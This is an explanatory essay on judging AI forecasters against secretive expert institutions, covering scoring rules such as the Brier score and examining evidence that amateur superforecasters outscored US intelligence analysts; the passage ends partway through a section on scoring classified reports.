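# Judging whether an AI system outperforms experts whose reasoning cannot be inspected

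## What makes hidden reasoning hard to judge, and how is accuracy scored?

An AI forecaster is an AI system that gives probabilities for future events, usually a language model with search tools and added software. Governments already employ people to make such forecasts, and some of them cannot show outsiders how they reach their answers. Intelligence agencies are the standard example of such an opaque expert institution. When an AI forecaster and an agency disagree, an overseer (a person or body) must decide whose conclusion to act on, usually knowing too little about the subject to settle the matter alone.

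Suppose an AI forecaster puts the chance that one country will attack another within six months at 80%, and an intelligence agency puts it at 30%. The AI gives several pages of reasoning based on public reports of troop movements and past crises. The agency gives only the number and says its evidence is secret. An outsider can't tell from the number whether the agency has intercepted an order sending the troops home or knows nothing beyond what the newspapers have reported.

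Disagreements of this kind matter more now that AI forecasts are good enough to take seriously. In the summer of 2026, the best systems probably matched superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) on one public benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026).

### Secret evidence, tacit judgement and unstated confidence

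Secrecy is the obvious obstacle. The agency could write out its case and a reader with the right clearance could check it, but the public and often the overseer cannot. They have only the conclusion, its date, some general knowledge of what the agency can collect, and the word of any cleared reviewer willing to vouch for the work.

Tacit judgement is harder to inspect than classified evidence because there is no document to declassify. An analyst who has followed a regime for twenty years may judge a threatening speech to be bluster without being able to say why. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) counts such know-how as part of expertise. On his account, an expert has a stock of true beliefs and the skill to apply them to new questions. A security clearance gives an outsider no access to that skill, so the outsider can only compare what the analyst concluded in each case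 with what then happened.

Sometimes, too, experts reveal their conclusion and never say how sure they are. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year as a "serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who tells the story in *Words of Estimative Probability*, had in mind something on the gloomy side, about 65%. Members of the Board of National Estimates gave Kent figures from 20% to 80%, according to an account by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin that Collins (2018) quotes in *How likely is “likely”?*

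Ten years later, the US joint chiefs of staff thought the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had roughly a 30% chance of success, and told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly took it as something better (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*). Wark's survey *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which the CIA released in 1994, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and its near equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

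*ICD 203*, the analytic standards of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, now gives US analysts an official scale that ties seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certainly", to ranges of probability. It also requires them to separate likelihood, which is the chance of the event, from confidence, which describes the amount and quality of the source material and how well the analysts understand the topic. An agency can therefore report a 30% likelihood with high or low confidence, and an overseer would want to know which. A paper from the National Intelligence University explains that agencies drew the lines between confidence levels differently because the 2007 version of the directive did not define them. A former analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalls in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the official probability framework.

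When experts don't state their confidence as a number, an outsider has to translate their words into a probability, and the accuracy score depends on that translation. If an expert says there is a "serious possibility" of an attack and no attack comes, a reader who took the phrase to mean 20% will rate the estimate as more accurate than a reader who took it to mean 80%.

### Goldman's novice and two experts

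Goldman's problem concerns a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in the field, or none firm enough to use, and cannot become an expert before the decision falls due. Goldman asks whether such a person can ever have good grounds for trusting one of the two over the other, and examines five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert gives, including replies to the other
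- agreement from further experts
- appraisals by people who judge expertise, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' past track records

Arguments are a weak guide for a novice even when experts state all their reasoning, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot check whether they are true. The novice can still watch how each side handles objections. If one side answers every objection and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first has greater expertise, though Goldman warns that well-coached speakers can give the same impression.

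Even this indirect test fails when the evidence is secret, because an agency that may not disclose its evidence loses every exchange by default. That result reflects the classification rules, so it would be a mistake to count it as a win for the AI. Fluent arguments are also easy to produce. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, remarks that experts and language models share a talent for plausible self-justification.

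An outsider can still see whether other experts agree, but usually cannot see whether they reached their views independently, which affects how much their agreement is worth. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that a second believer adds evidence only if that person is more likely to side with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and each expert is three times as likely to believe it if it is true as if it is false. One expert's belief raises the probability to 75%. A second expert who independently reached the same view raises it to 90%. A second expert who simply follows the first leaves it at 75%, and so would a hundred more followers. Six agencies that all say 30% may have six separate bodies of evidence, or they may have read the same intercepted message. Agreement among several AI forecasters can be uninformative for the same reason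 if they use the same underlying model or the same news stories.

Third-party appraisals work somewhat better. A reviewer with clearance can read the secret file and report on it without revealing its contents. But the overseer then has to judge the reviewer, who often comes from the experts' profession and shares its assumptions. Goldman makes a similar point about credentials, which ultimately depend on agreement with whoever awards them. A reviewer can help less when the experts' judgement is tacit, because there is no written argument to review.

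Outsiders can often see a source's interests without understanding its reasoning. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations had unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader can see the problem there without following the pharmacology. In the case of the 80% and the 30%, though, both sides plausibly have something at stake. An agency may fear the blame for a missed attack more than the embarrassment of a false alarm, and the company behind the AI has a product to sell. The overseer can know which way a source leans and still not know how far to correct for it.

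That leaves the track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best source of evidence. Goldman's example is a statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Hardly anyone in 2000 could say whether it was true, but on the day, anyone in the street will know. The statement will then have gone from esoteric to exoteric (checkable by ordinary people). Someone who is repeatedly right about such statements in advance must have some special way of knowing, even if the novice never learns what it is. People judge car mechanics this way all the time. The method works equally well for a secret file, an analyst's feel for a regime and a neural network, because it doesn't require anyone to inspect the reasoning.

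Using a track record has its own requirements. Goldman concedes that novices can only occasionally get hold of the records they need; a juror, for example, cannot look up how often each expert witness has been right. Someone also has to decide which past questions resemble the present one, which can itself take expertise. A good record on elections may say little about surprise attacks. The experts must also have said something definite enough to score, and "serious possibility" is too vague. A track record is still usable when the evidence is secret or the judgement is tacit, as long as someone outside sees the forecasts and the outcomes, but not when the experts leave their confidence unstated.

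### The Brier score

The usual way to score a record of probabilities comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the gap between the forecast and what happened. For a yes-or-no event, write the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, and count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

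A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The score for a record is the average over its questions. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

If the attack in the opening example takes place, the AI's 80% scores 0.04 and the agency's 30% scores 0.49. If it does not, the AI scores 0.64 and the agency 0.09. A single outcome is weak evidence about which is the better forecaster, since an event with a true probability of 30% still happens three times in ten. A forecast stated without a number has no definite score. No attack followed the 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia, so its phrase scores 0.04 if it meant 20%, 0.42 if it meant Kent's 65%, and 0.64 if it meant 80%.

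Two versions of the Brier score are in use. Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes". For a yes-or-no question this doubles the result, so the scale runs from 0 to 2, a 70% forecast scores 0.18 if the event happens and 0.98 if it doesn't, and constant 50% forecasts score 0.5. Many later authors use the 0-to-1 version. A score of 0.3 is worse than constant 50% forecasts would earn on the 0-to-1 scale but clearly better than they would earn on the 0-to-2 scale, so readers need to know which scale each study uses before comparing scores.

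Specialists also mix up the two scales. Mellers and colleagues define the score as the two-part sum, but for a 60% forecast that proves right they print 0.16, which is the answer on the 0-to-1 scale. Their sum gives 0.32. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, an introduction to the subject, gives the score to beat (leaving out the minus sign) as 0.5 for a place where it rains on half of all days and 0.09 for a place where it rains on one day in ten. The 0.09 is on the 0-to-1 scale, where the 0.5 should be 0.25.

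In MacKay's rain example, a forecaster in the dry place can score 0.09 by saying 10% every day, with no skill beyond knowing the base rate (how often the event happens in general). A forecaster in the wet place would need real skill to get near 0.09. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events and different frequencies. Comparing an AI's score on one set of questions with an agency's score on another therefore does not show which forecasts better. The AI and the agency need to answer the same questions, preferably at the same time.

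### Why the score rewards honesty

Brier was worried about weather forecasters who played the system, choosing the forecast that would do best under the scoring rule over the one they believed. The squared gap removes the temptation. Let *p* be the probability a forecaster really believes and *q* the one the forecaster states. The expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

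The forecaster cannot control the first term on the right. The second is smallest, at zero, when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70%, 0.25 from saying 50% or 90%, and 0.30 from saying 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when only the honest forecast has the best expected score.

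Not all scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score does, and it uses the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. If it used the plain gap instead, someone who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration. The log score, a well-known alternative, also rewards honest forecasts. It takes the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, and its penalty is unlimited for a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then occurs.

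Prizes can bring back the incentive to misreport probabilities. MacKay, who runs football prediction tournaments in a university mathematics department, points out that when only the winner gets anything, players in second or third place near the end have a reason to gamble on bolder probabilities than they believe. MacKay once did the reverse, submitting cautious figures to protect a lead with a few games to go. Any bonus based on scores should be proportional to the score, with no threshold to clear. An overseer who promises to adopt whichever source scores highest creates the same incentive to misreport.

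### Calibration and telling events apart

Two different virtues go into a good Brier score. Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events called 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is the ability to tell events apart, giving high probabilities to those that will happen and low ones to those that will not. With forecasts grouped by the probability stated, the average score splits exactly:

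Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. If a fraction *f* of the events happen, it equals *f*(1 − *f*).

If 30 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who says 30% every time has perfect calibration, no resolution and a score of 0.21. A second forecaster splits the events into two groups of 50 and says 10% for one group, where 5 events happen, and 50% for the other, where 25 happen. Calibration is again perfect, and the score improves to 0.17. A third forecaster makes the same split but says 30% and 90%. This forecaster knows as much as the second about which events are more likely, but scores 0.27, which is worse than saying 30% every time.

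Brier found a real case of this in 85 forecasts of rain. When forecasters gave rain a probability of 80% or more, it rained half the time; when they gave it less than 20%, it rained 7% of the time. They ranked the chances of rain correctly but set the probabilities too high, and Brier suggested that they adjust their scale. An overseer can make the same adjustment for an agency with a long enough record, reading its 80% as 50%, but cannot correct a source this way if it can't tell likely events from unlikely ones.

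Coarse language reduces the resolution of forecasts. Mellers and colleagues report that when researchers rounded tournament forecasts to seven unequal steps, imitating the official intelligence scale, the average Brier score got 0.5% worse for untrained individuals and 6.1% worse for superforecasters. A verbal scale hides more of the skill of better experts, which makes it hard to judge from such a scale how good they are.

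### The Brier Index

Brier scores are hard to read, because their units are squared probabilities and small is good. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed a conversion that the ForecastBench benchmark has adopted:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Perfect foresight scores 100, always forecasting 50% scores 50, and always being certain of the wrong outcome scores 0. The formula assumes the 0-to-1 scale, so entering a 0-to-2 score by mistake would give someone who always forecasts 50% a score of 29 instead of 50.

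A forecaster would get an index of 70 by assigning a 70% probability to everything that happened and 30% to everything that did not. This does not mean being right 70% of the time. A forecaster who assigned 51% and 49% instead would be on the right side of every question but have an index of only 51.

The index also doesn't always reward honest forecasts, unlike the Brier score it comes from. Its inventors first said that it was strictly proper, but withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers objected. On a single question, the index falls in direct proportion to the gap between forecast and outcome, so it rewards exaggeration. This effect shrinks as the number of questions grows, and Kučinskas and colleagues calculate that with ten independent questions the best strategy is already very close to reporting one's true beliefs. ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before converting them,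 so its ranking is the same under either measure.

### Markets, polls and combined forecasts

Many forecasts in this field come from groups, and a prediction market is one way to combine a group's views into a single number. Participants trade contracts that might pay one dollar if an event happens, and observers read a price of 62 cents as a probability of 62%. Some markets use play money instead. Anyone who thinks the price is too low has a reason to buy, which pushes it up, and people who stake more have more influence.

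In a prediction poll, people state their probabilities directly and a formula combines them. The formula's designer can give more weight to recent forecasts or to people with good track records.

Combining forecasts is called aggregation, and even a plain average helps. If two people say 60% and 80% and the event happens, they score 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10, while their average forecast of 70% scores a slightly better 0.09. MacKay explains that, for proper scores quite generally, the average forecast does at least as well as the forecasters do on average. It can still do worse than the best forecaster, which matters when the group consists of one AI and one agency.

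Extremizing pushes a combined forecast towards 0 or 1 to correct for averaging, which understates what a group knows when its members hold different evidence. If several people each reach 70% on separate grounds, someone who knew all of those grounds would be more confident than 70%. The Good Judgment Project, the university team that won the US intelligence community's forecasting tournaments of 2011 to 2015, averaged its forecasts on a scale of odds and then raised the result to a power estimated from past data. With a power of 2, a combined forecast of 70% (odds of 7 to 3) becomes odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%, and a combined 30% becomes about 16%. If the members all read the same newspaper, extremizing is a mistake, and the power estimated from past data should be smaller.

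Mellers and colleagues report that the team's full formula, which also discounted old forecasts and gave more weight to people with better records or more effort, beat the simple average of a control group's forecasts by as much as 60%. A gap that size could easily outweigh a difference in knowledge between two groups of people. When a poll with a tuned formula outscores a market of professionals, the formula may explain part of the difference.

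## Did amateur forecasters beat analysts who had secret information?

A weighted poll of amateur forecasters, some of them superforecasters, scored about 35% better than a play-money market of intelligence analysts. When both groups used markets, the amateurs led by about 10%, which may have been luck. These results support a weaker claim than the one that became the standard example of outsiders beating an opaque expert institution. That claim dates from November 2013, when a newspaper columnist reported that the best amateurs were about 30% more accurate than analysts who could read intercepted messages.

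### The ACE tournament

The amateurs took part in Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a tournament that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran over four seasons from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams competed at the start, and each recruited its own forecasters and chose how to combine their answers into a single probability.

The intelligence community picked the questions, on topics including oil prices, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Most questions had two possible outcomes, though some had as many as five and others were conditional on another event. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that questions in the first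 two seasons stayed open for 102 days on average.

Forecasters could revise their probabilities as often as they liked. The score for each question was the average of the daily Brier scores, on the 0-to-2 scale, over the days it was open, so a team gained by being right early.

"Amateur" here means only that the forecasters were not professional intelligence analysts. The Good Judgment Project, which won the forecasting tournament, recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. They needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests before starting. Almost two thirds had some postgraduate training.

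Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania led the winning project. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's Brier score was 60% lower than that of the control group, whose members worked alone and without training, and 40% lower than those of the other teams. This doesn't mean that the project was right 60% more often than the control group. Its best methods gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. IARPA dropped the other teams after two seasons, according to Collins in *Better forecasting*.

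### How the Good Judgment Project won

The project randomly assigned its forecasters to different conditions within the tournament. Some took a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to look for a base rate, average several estimates and beware of overconfidence. Some worked alone, some saw the spread of other people's forecasts, and some shared news and criticism in online teams of up to 25. Trained forecasters did better than untrained ones in each of the first two seasons, and teams did better than people working alone.

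After the first season the project put its 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, into five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. Their lead grew in the second season, whereas their scores should have moved back towards the average if luck had put them at the top. On questions open for at least a month, superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first week and 0.07 in the last. Trained members of ordinary teams scored 0.40 and 0.16, and untrained people working alone scored 0.46 and 0.26.

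It is less certain that training and teamwork caused the better scores. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a later reanalysis of the same two seasons, estimated each person's underlying ability from the pattern of their forecasts. After controlling for other variables, it found that the effects of training and teamwork mostly shrank or vanished, and some reversed. It also found that superforecasters differed from the other forecasters in how strategically they responded, which makes it hard to tell what caused their better scores, though the scores themselves are unchanged.

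The biggest single gain came from statistics. Tetlock and colleagues credit recruitment, training and better working conditions with about 10% each, and the method of combining forecasts with a further 35% over plain averaging. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, describe the formula that the project used in the fourth season, with settings estimated from the earlier ones:

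- It dropped stale forecasts. For ordinary teams it kept only the most recent 20%.
- It gave more weight to people who had good records, updated often, spent more time on the site and scored well on tests of intelligence and political knowledge. In the ordinary teams, the most accurate person counted about 16 times as much as the median one.
- It extremized the result, with a power of 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters. A combined 70% became 78% for the ordinary teams and 75% for the superforecasters.

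### The analysts' market

The analysts made their forecasts on a separate platform, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), which IARPA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence opened in 2010 on the agencies' classified network. Traders used points because real money might have created conflicts of interest. In *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) estimate that 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts before the funding ran out in 2020, an average of about 44 each over the market's whole life. The Good Judgment Project paid forecasters only if they made at least 25 forecasts in a single season, and most of its forecasters made considerably more.

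A market on a secret network can only have so many traders, and someone who wants to buy may find nobody willing to sell. The ICPM got round this with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of any trade. The usual design is the logarithmic market scoring rule. For a contract that pays $100 if the answer is yes, the price depends on how many shares traders have bought on each side:

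price of yes = $100 × e^(yes shares / *b*) ÷ (e^(yes shares / *b*) + e^(no shares / *b*))

The constant *b* determines how far a purchase moves the price. The Good Judgment Project also ran play-money markets of this kind, with *b* set at 250 and a starting balance of $10,000 for each trader. Someone who bought 100 yes shares in a new market paid about $5,500 and moved the price from $50 to $59.87. A trader who thought the true probability was 90% would have spent more than half of the starting balance to move the market's forecast by about ten points.

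The ICPM's price was not the agencies' official judgement. Stastny and Lehner found the market more accurate than the agencies' written reports, but Mandel (2019) disputes this result in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*.

### How "30 percent better" spread

The figure became public on 1 November 2013 in David Ignatius's Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed*. Ignatius was writing about the National Security Agency's mass collection of phone and internet data, which Edward Snowden had recently exposed, and wanted to show that more secret data does not necessarily produce better predictions. Citing an unnamed participant in the project, he wrote that the top forecasters had performed "about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts". The column did not give any scores or the number of questions, or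 explain how the forecasts were combined.

Members of the project repeated the claim. Tetlock put the margin over the classified market at "25 or 30 percent", as quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Mellers and others wrote in a 2017 paper that superforecasters had beaten US intelligence analysts on the same questions by roughly 30%. In 2024, Atanasov and colleagues wrote that elite forecasters in team polls had been more accurate than analysts with classified access. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, still claimed a lead of over 30% on its website in March 2026, under a heading about superforecasters beating all their direct competitors. Longterm Wiki's *The Superforecasters Track Record* includes a copy of that page, but its summary refers to the analysts as "CIA analysts".

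Ignatius compared the top forecasters with the average for analysts, which is easier to beat than a market price that combines many analysts' views. Later writers dropped "average" and replaced "top forecasters" with "superforecasters".

Much of what outsiders know about the evidence comes from *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022; the first two are forum names), an audit by the research consultancy Arb, and from the online discussion that followed it. Mellers, Atanasov and Good Judgment all cite an unpublished paper for the claim, by Seth Goldstein, who managed ACE at IARPA, and three colleagues. Ignatius cannot have got the number from that paper, because its data run from August 2013 to May 2014 and, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at Good Judgment, fewer than a fifth of its questions had closed when his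 column appeared. They suggest that Ignatius might have seen results from the previous season, but they don't know. Christian Ruhl, who has co-written a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, commented under the audit that someone had leaked ACE results to Ignatius.

### What Goldstein and colleagues compared

Goldstein and colleagues compared the ICPM's prices with about twenty of the Good Judgment Project's methods for combining forecasts, using 139 questions that ran both in ACE's third season and on the ICPM. The ICPM scored about 0.23 and the project's best method about 0.15, which is 34.7% lower when calculated from the unrounded scores. These are averages of daily Brier scores, where lower is better, almost certainly on the tournament's 0-to-2 scale. Both are far better than the 0.5 that constant 50% forecasts earn on that scale.

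The best method, All Surveys Logit, used the same ingredients as the fourth-season formula. It took recent forecasts from the project's polls, weighted them by past accuracy, expertise and psychological profile, and then extremized the result. The polls included superforecasters and a much larger number of ordinary volunteers. Good Judgment confirmed to Arb in March 2022 that the study had no pool of superforecasters alone. The paper cited for the claim that superforecasters beat the analysts by 30% therefore does not directly support it. Arb first used the same wording in its post and later corrected the post.

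Goldstein and colleagues also picked All Surveys Logit as the winner after seeing the scores. The best of twenty methods will usually look somewhat better than it is, because some of its lead is luck. They reply that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it. This is a fairly good answer, because the result clearly didn't depend on one unusual formula. But the methods used overlapping forecasts on the same questions, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Choosing the method in hindsight probably explains only a small part of the 35% gap.

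A more serious problem is that the study compared a poll with a market. The project's formula could give more weight to people with good records, whereas a market gives more influence to those who stake more. The best poll therefore had two possible advantages, its people and its formula, and the headline figure doesn't separate them.

The project also ran its own prediction markets that season, which allow a closer comparison. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), a think-tank article by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run Arb, puts the amateurs' lead in that comparison at about 10%, which was not statistically significant. On an ICPM score of 0.23, a 10% lead is a gap of about 0.02. In the fourth season, with 136 questions, Atanasov and colleagues had a standard error of about 0.014 when they compared one crowd's market with another's. If the third season was similar, a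 gap of 0.02 would be about one and a half standard errors, and chance alone produces gaps that big fairly often.

According to technicalities and colleagues, the plain average of the amateurs' forecasts, with no weighting or extremizing, did notably worse than the analysts' Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM). Whether the Good Judgment Project finished well ahead of the analysts, slightly ahead, or behind therefore depends on how its forecasts are combined.

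The scoring rule may also have helped the poll a little. It averages scores over the days a question is open, which rewards exaggeration when an event could close the question early. Suppose that on the first day of a 100-day question, a forecaster sees a 10% chance of a coup on day 10, which would close the question, and no chance of one after that. The first day's forecast makes up a tenth of the question's score if the coup happens and a hundredth if it doesn't. The forecast with the best expected score is then about 53%, although the forecaster believes 10%. Poll forecasters had a reason to exaggerate like this because the project ranked them by this rule. The study scored ICPM traders by the same rule, although they had no such reason.

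### Do polls beat markets?

The share of the 35% gap that came from the format depends on how much better polls generally are than markets. Arb concluded in 2022 that polls with clever aggregation beat markets, at least when the markets have few traders and use play money. The evidence from ACE is more mixed. Tetlock and colleagues judged in 2014 that teams and markets improved accuracy about equally. AI Impacts quotes an estimate that markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and that superforecaster teams beat markets by 15% to 30%. In an earlier experiment by Atanasov and others, however, team polls beat a market while the outcome was still months off, and the two were roughly level in the last few weeks.

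Some of this disagreement comes from differences in market design. In that earlier experiment, traders could deal only with one another. In ACE's third season, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to either that kind of market or one with an automated market maker, using the same 147 questions. The market with the automated market maker was more accurate, especially on questions that attracted few traders. Since the ICPM also had a market maker, the older results probably overstate its disadvantage.

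The fourth season offers the best comparison, because the project ran both formats with ordinary forecasters and with superforecasters. Atanasov and colleagues report these average scores on 136 questions:

| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market with automated market maker | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Weighted and extremized team poll | 0.203 | 0.156 |

The poll beat the market by 6% among ordinary forecasters and by 10% among superforecasters, but the difference between the formats was not significant. Superforecasters beat ordinary forecasters by 20% in the markets and 23% in the polls, although there were fewer than a third as many of them. A plain average of the superforecasters' polls scored 15% better than the full formula applied to the ordinary teams. The superforecasters were mainly better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not,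 since the ordinary crowds were at least as well calibrated. Many superforecasters chose whether to join the market or the poll, so the difference between formats in their group may partly reflect who chose each one.

Nobody in the table had secret information, yet the superforecasters' poll scored 27% better than the ordinary amateurs' market. That is most of the gap between the project's best method and the ICPM a year earlier. The third season looks similar. If the amateurs' market was about 10% better than the ICPM, it scored roughly 0.21, and the project's best poll beat that by more than a quarter. Tetlock's remark about "25 or 30 percent" is consistent with this, because he added that superforecasters were beating the project's own market by about the same margin. By that account, the ICPM and the amateurs' market performed about equally well.

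These figures also weaken part of Arb's explanation. In the discussion under the audit, Yagudin argued that a better formula would have considerably reduced the analysts' deficit, because the project's market and its best poll drew on more or less the same people. But in the third season, all the project's active superforecasters, about 126 people, were working in polls and none were in its markets. Their forecasts could therefore contribute to All Surveys Logit but not to the amateurs' market price, so better forecasters probably explain some of the advantage that seems to come from the formula.

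### Good Judgment's reply

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accept much of the criticism. They acknowledge that imprecise language on the company's website added to the confusion. They also say that no data exist on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst, and that nobody ran a superforecaster market in the third season to compare with the ICPM. But they maintain that the study by Goldstein and colleagues clearly shows that the project's methods were 34.7% more accurate than the ICPM.

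They also argue, indirectly, that a superforecaster market would presumably have beaten the ICPM. The project did run such a market in the fourth season, and the project's chief data scientist found no significant difference between it and All Surveys Logit on the same questions. All Surveys Logit had beaten the ICPM by 34.7% the year before.

The argument is reasonable, but it combines results from different years, and failing to find a difference between two methods does not show that they are equally good. Still, the table above leads to a similar estimate. If an ordinary amateur market was 10% better than the ICPM, and a superforecaster market was 20% better than an ordinary one, the superforecasters would have led the ICPM by about 28%. The 10% lead may not be real, but without it the superforecasters would still have led by about 20%.

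Superforecasters in a market of their own would probably have beaten the ICPM, but they would have been a group chosen for accuracy competing against whichever analysts chose to trade. A comparable group of analysts, the top 2% of the ICPM's 4,300 participants, would be 86 people, and nobody has published a forecast from such a group. Good Judgment has evidence that choosing people by their track records works very well, but not that amateurs chosen this way would beat analysts chosen this way.

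### What could explain the gap

Goldstein and colleagues considered several explanations, including how the project combined forecasts, its payments to forecasters, and the effect of secrecy on the analysts' judgement. A commenter on the audit asked how anyone could distinguish between these, and Yagudin conceded that existing research supports saying that combining forecasts was "likely partly" the reason, and probably not much more.

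Pay is the easiest explanation to discount. The project's volunteers got a $250 gift certificate for a season in which they made at least 25 forecasts, regardless of accuracy. That may have kept people from dropping out, but it gave them no financial reason to be accurate. The main reward for accuracy was a public leaderboard.

Differences in effort could matter more. Good Judgment's forecasters had signed up for a forecasting competition, and many updated their answers for months. Ruhl suggests that some analysts may have treated the ICPM as a game or a break from work. If so, the ICPM's score would reflect how seriously analysts took an optional exercise as well as how much they knew. The published average of 44 forecasts per person is consistent with this, but it doesn't measure how hard anyone thought.

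Having secret information might have made the analysts less accurate. Ruhl cites experiments in which people gave secret information more weight than public information because they assumed it was higher quality. An analyst who makes this mistake could read a genuine intercept and then forecast worse than someone who had read only the newspapers. Tetlock told Ignatius that too much information can also overwhelm analysts and make them less accurate. Alternatively, the secret information may have helped a little, and the amateurs' extra effort may have cancelled the benefit. Either explanation would produce roughly the results seen when each group used a market.

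Separating the explanations would have required a study that varied one factor at a time. It could have polled analysts on the same questions and combined their forecasts with the project's formula. It could also have randomly chosen which analysts got access to classified files. The ICPM did neither, and much of the information about it remains classified. Even Good Judgment does not know which 139 of the third season's 161 questions the analysts answered, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison using the project's public data.

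## Did the tournaments test the agencies at their best?

The tournaments probably didn't test the agencies at their best. The amateurs competed against the ICPM, a market that analysts joined voluntarily and whose prices no agency endorsed. When a government asks its intelligence service about a possible war, it gets a written report rather than a market price, and the report's conclusion has been agreed on by specialists and approved by their managers. Researchers who scored such reports found that US ones were less accurate than the ICPM and Canadian ones were very accurate, so the answer depends heavily on how the researchers converted the agencies' words into numbers.

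### Who traded on the ICPM

The market had thousands of participants, but only several hundred traded regularly (Stastny and Lehner, 2018, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*). Traders chose their own questions, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa could stick to Ethiopia or trade on the price of the rouble. Outsiders don't know how often traders stayed within their specialties, and the ICPM's score therefore can't show how well specialists forecast in their own fields.

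The traders may also have been better forecasters than their colleagues. Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, points out that the market would attract analysts who like making forecasts and are comfortable with numbers. Traders could wait until they had something to add, revise when they liked, and see afterwards how they had done. An analyst writing a report usually has an assigned topic and a deadline, and must answer to managers for the result. Without more evidence, we can't tell whether the ICPM was more or less accurate than the agencies' official judgement.

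### Turning reports into probabilities

Stastny and Lehner tried to find out which, with funding from IARPA, the agency that had helped to set up the ICPM. They collected 41 classified reports from October 2012 to May 2014, each giving the consensus of leading specialists from several agencies, and drew 99 forecasts from them. In their fictional example, analysts write that a country will be "more at risk" of widespread violence and that they "cannot rule out" one group confronting another's militia. Stastny and Lehner turned this into the question of whether fighting between the groups would kill at least 100 people within a week before 1 January 2014. They wrote 71 of the 99 questions this precisely and kept the other 28 closer to the reports' vague wording.

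The reports contained no probabilities, so five experienced analysts who did not trade on the ICPM supplied them. For each question, a reader went through four steps:

1. State a personal probability before opening the report.
2. Read the report and estimate the probability that it implied.
3. Estimate what it implied in the light of events since publication.
4. State a personal probability again.

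Two thirds of the questions had two or three readers, and none had all five. The ICPM ran the same questions, and Stastny and Lehner compared each reading with the market price on the same day. On average, the market price differed from the outcome by 0.302 and the readings of the reports by 0.416. Using the same data, Mandel calculated Brier scores (on the 0-to-1 scale) of 0.188 for the market and 0.252 for the reports, which is about what someone who always says 50% would score.

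The market's score wasn't impressive either. Only about 18 of the 99 events happened, so a forecaster who knew that base rate in advance and gave every event an 18% chance would have scored about 0.15. The probabilities from both sources were too high overall. Readers interpreted the reports as giving 24 events a probability between 60% and 80%, and 8 of those happened. The market gave 15 events a probability in that range, and 4 happened.

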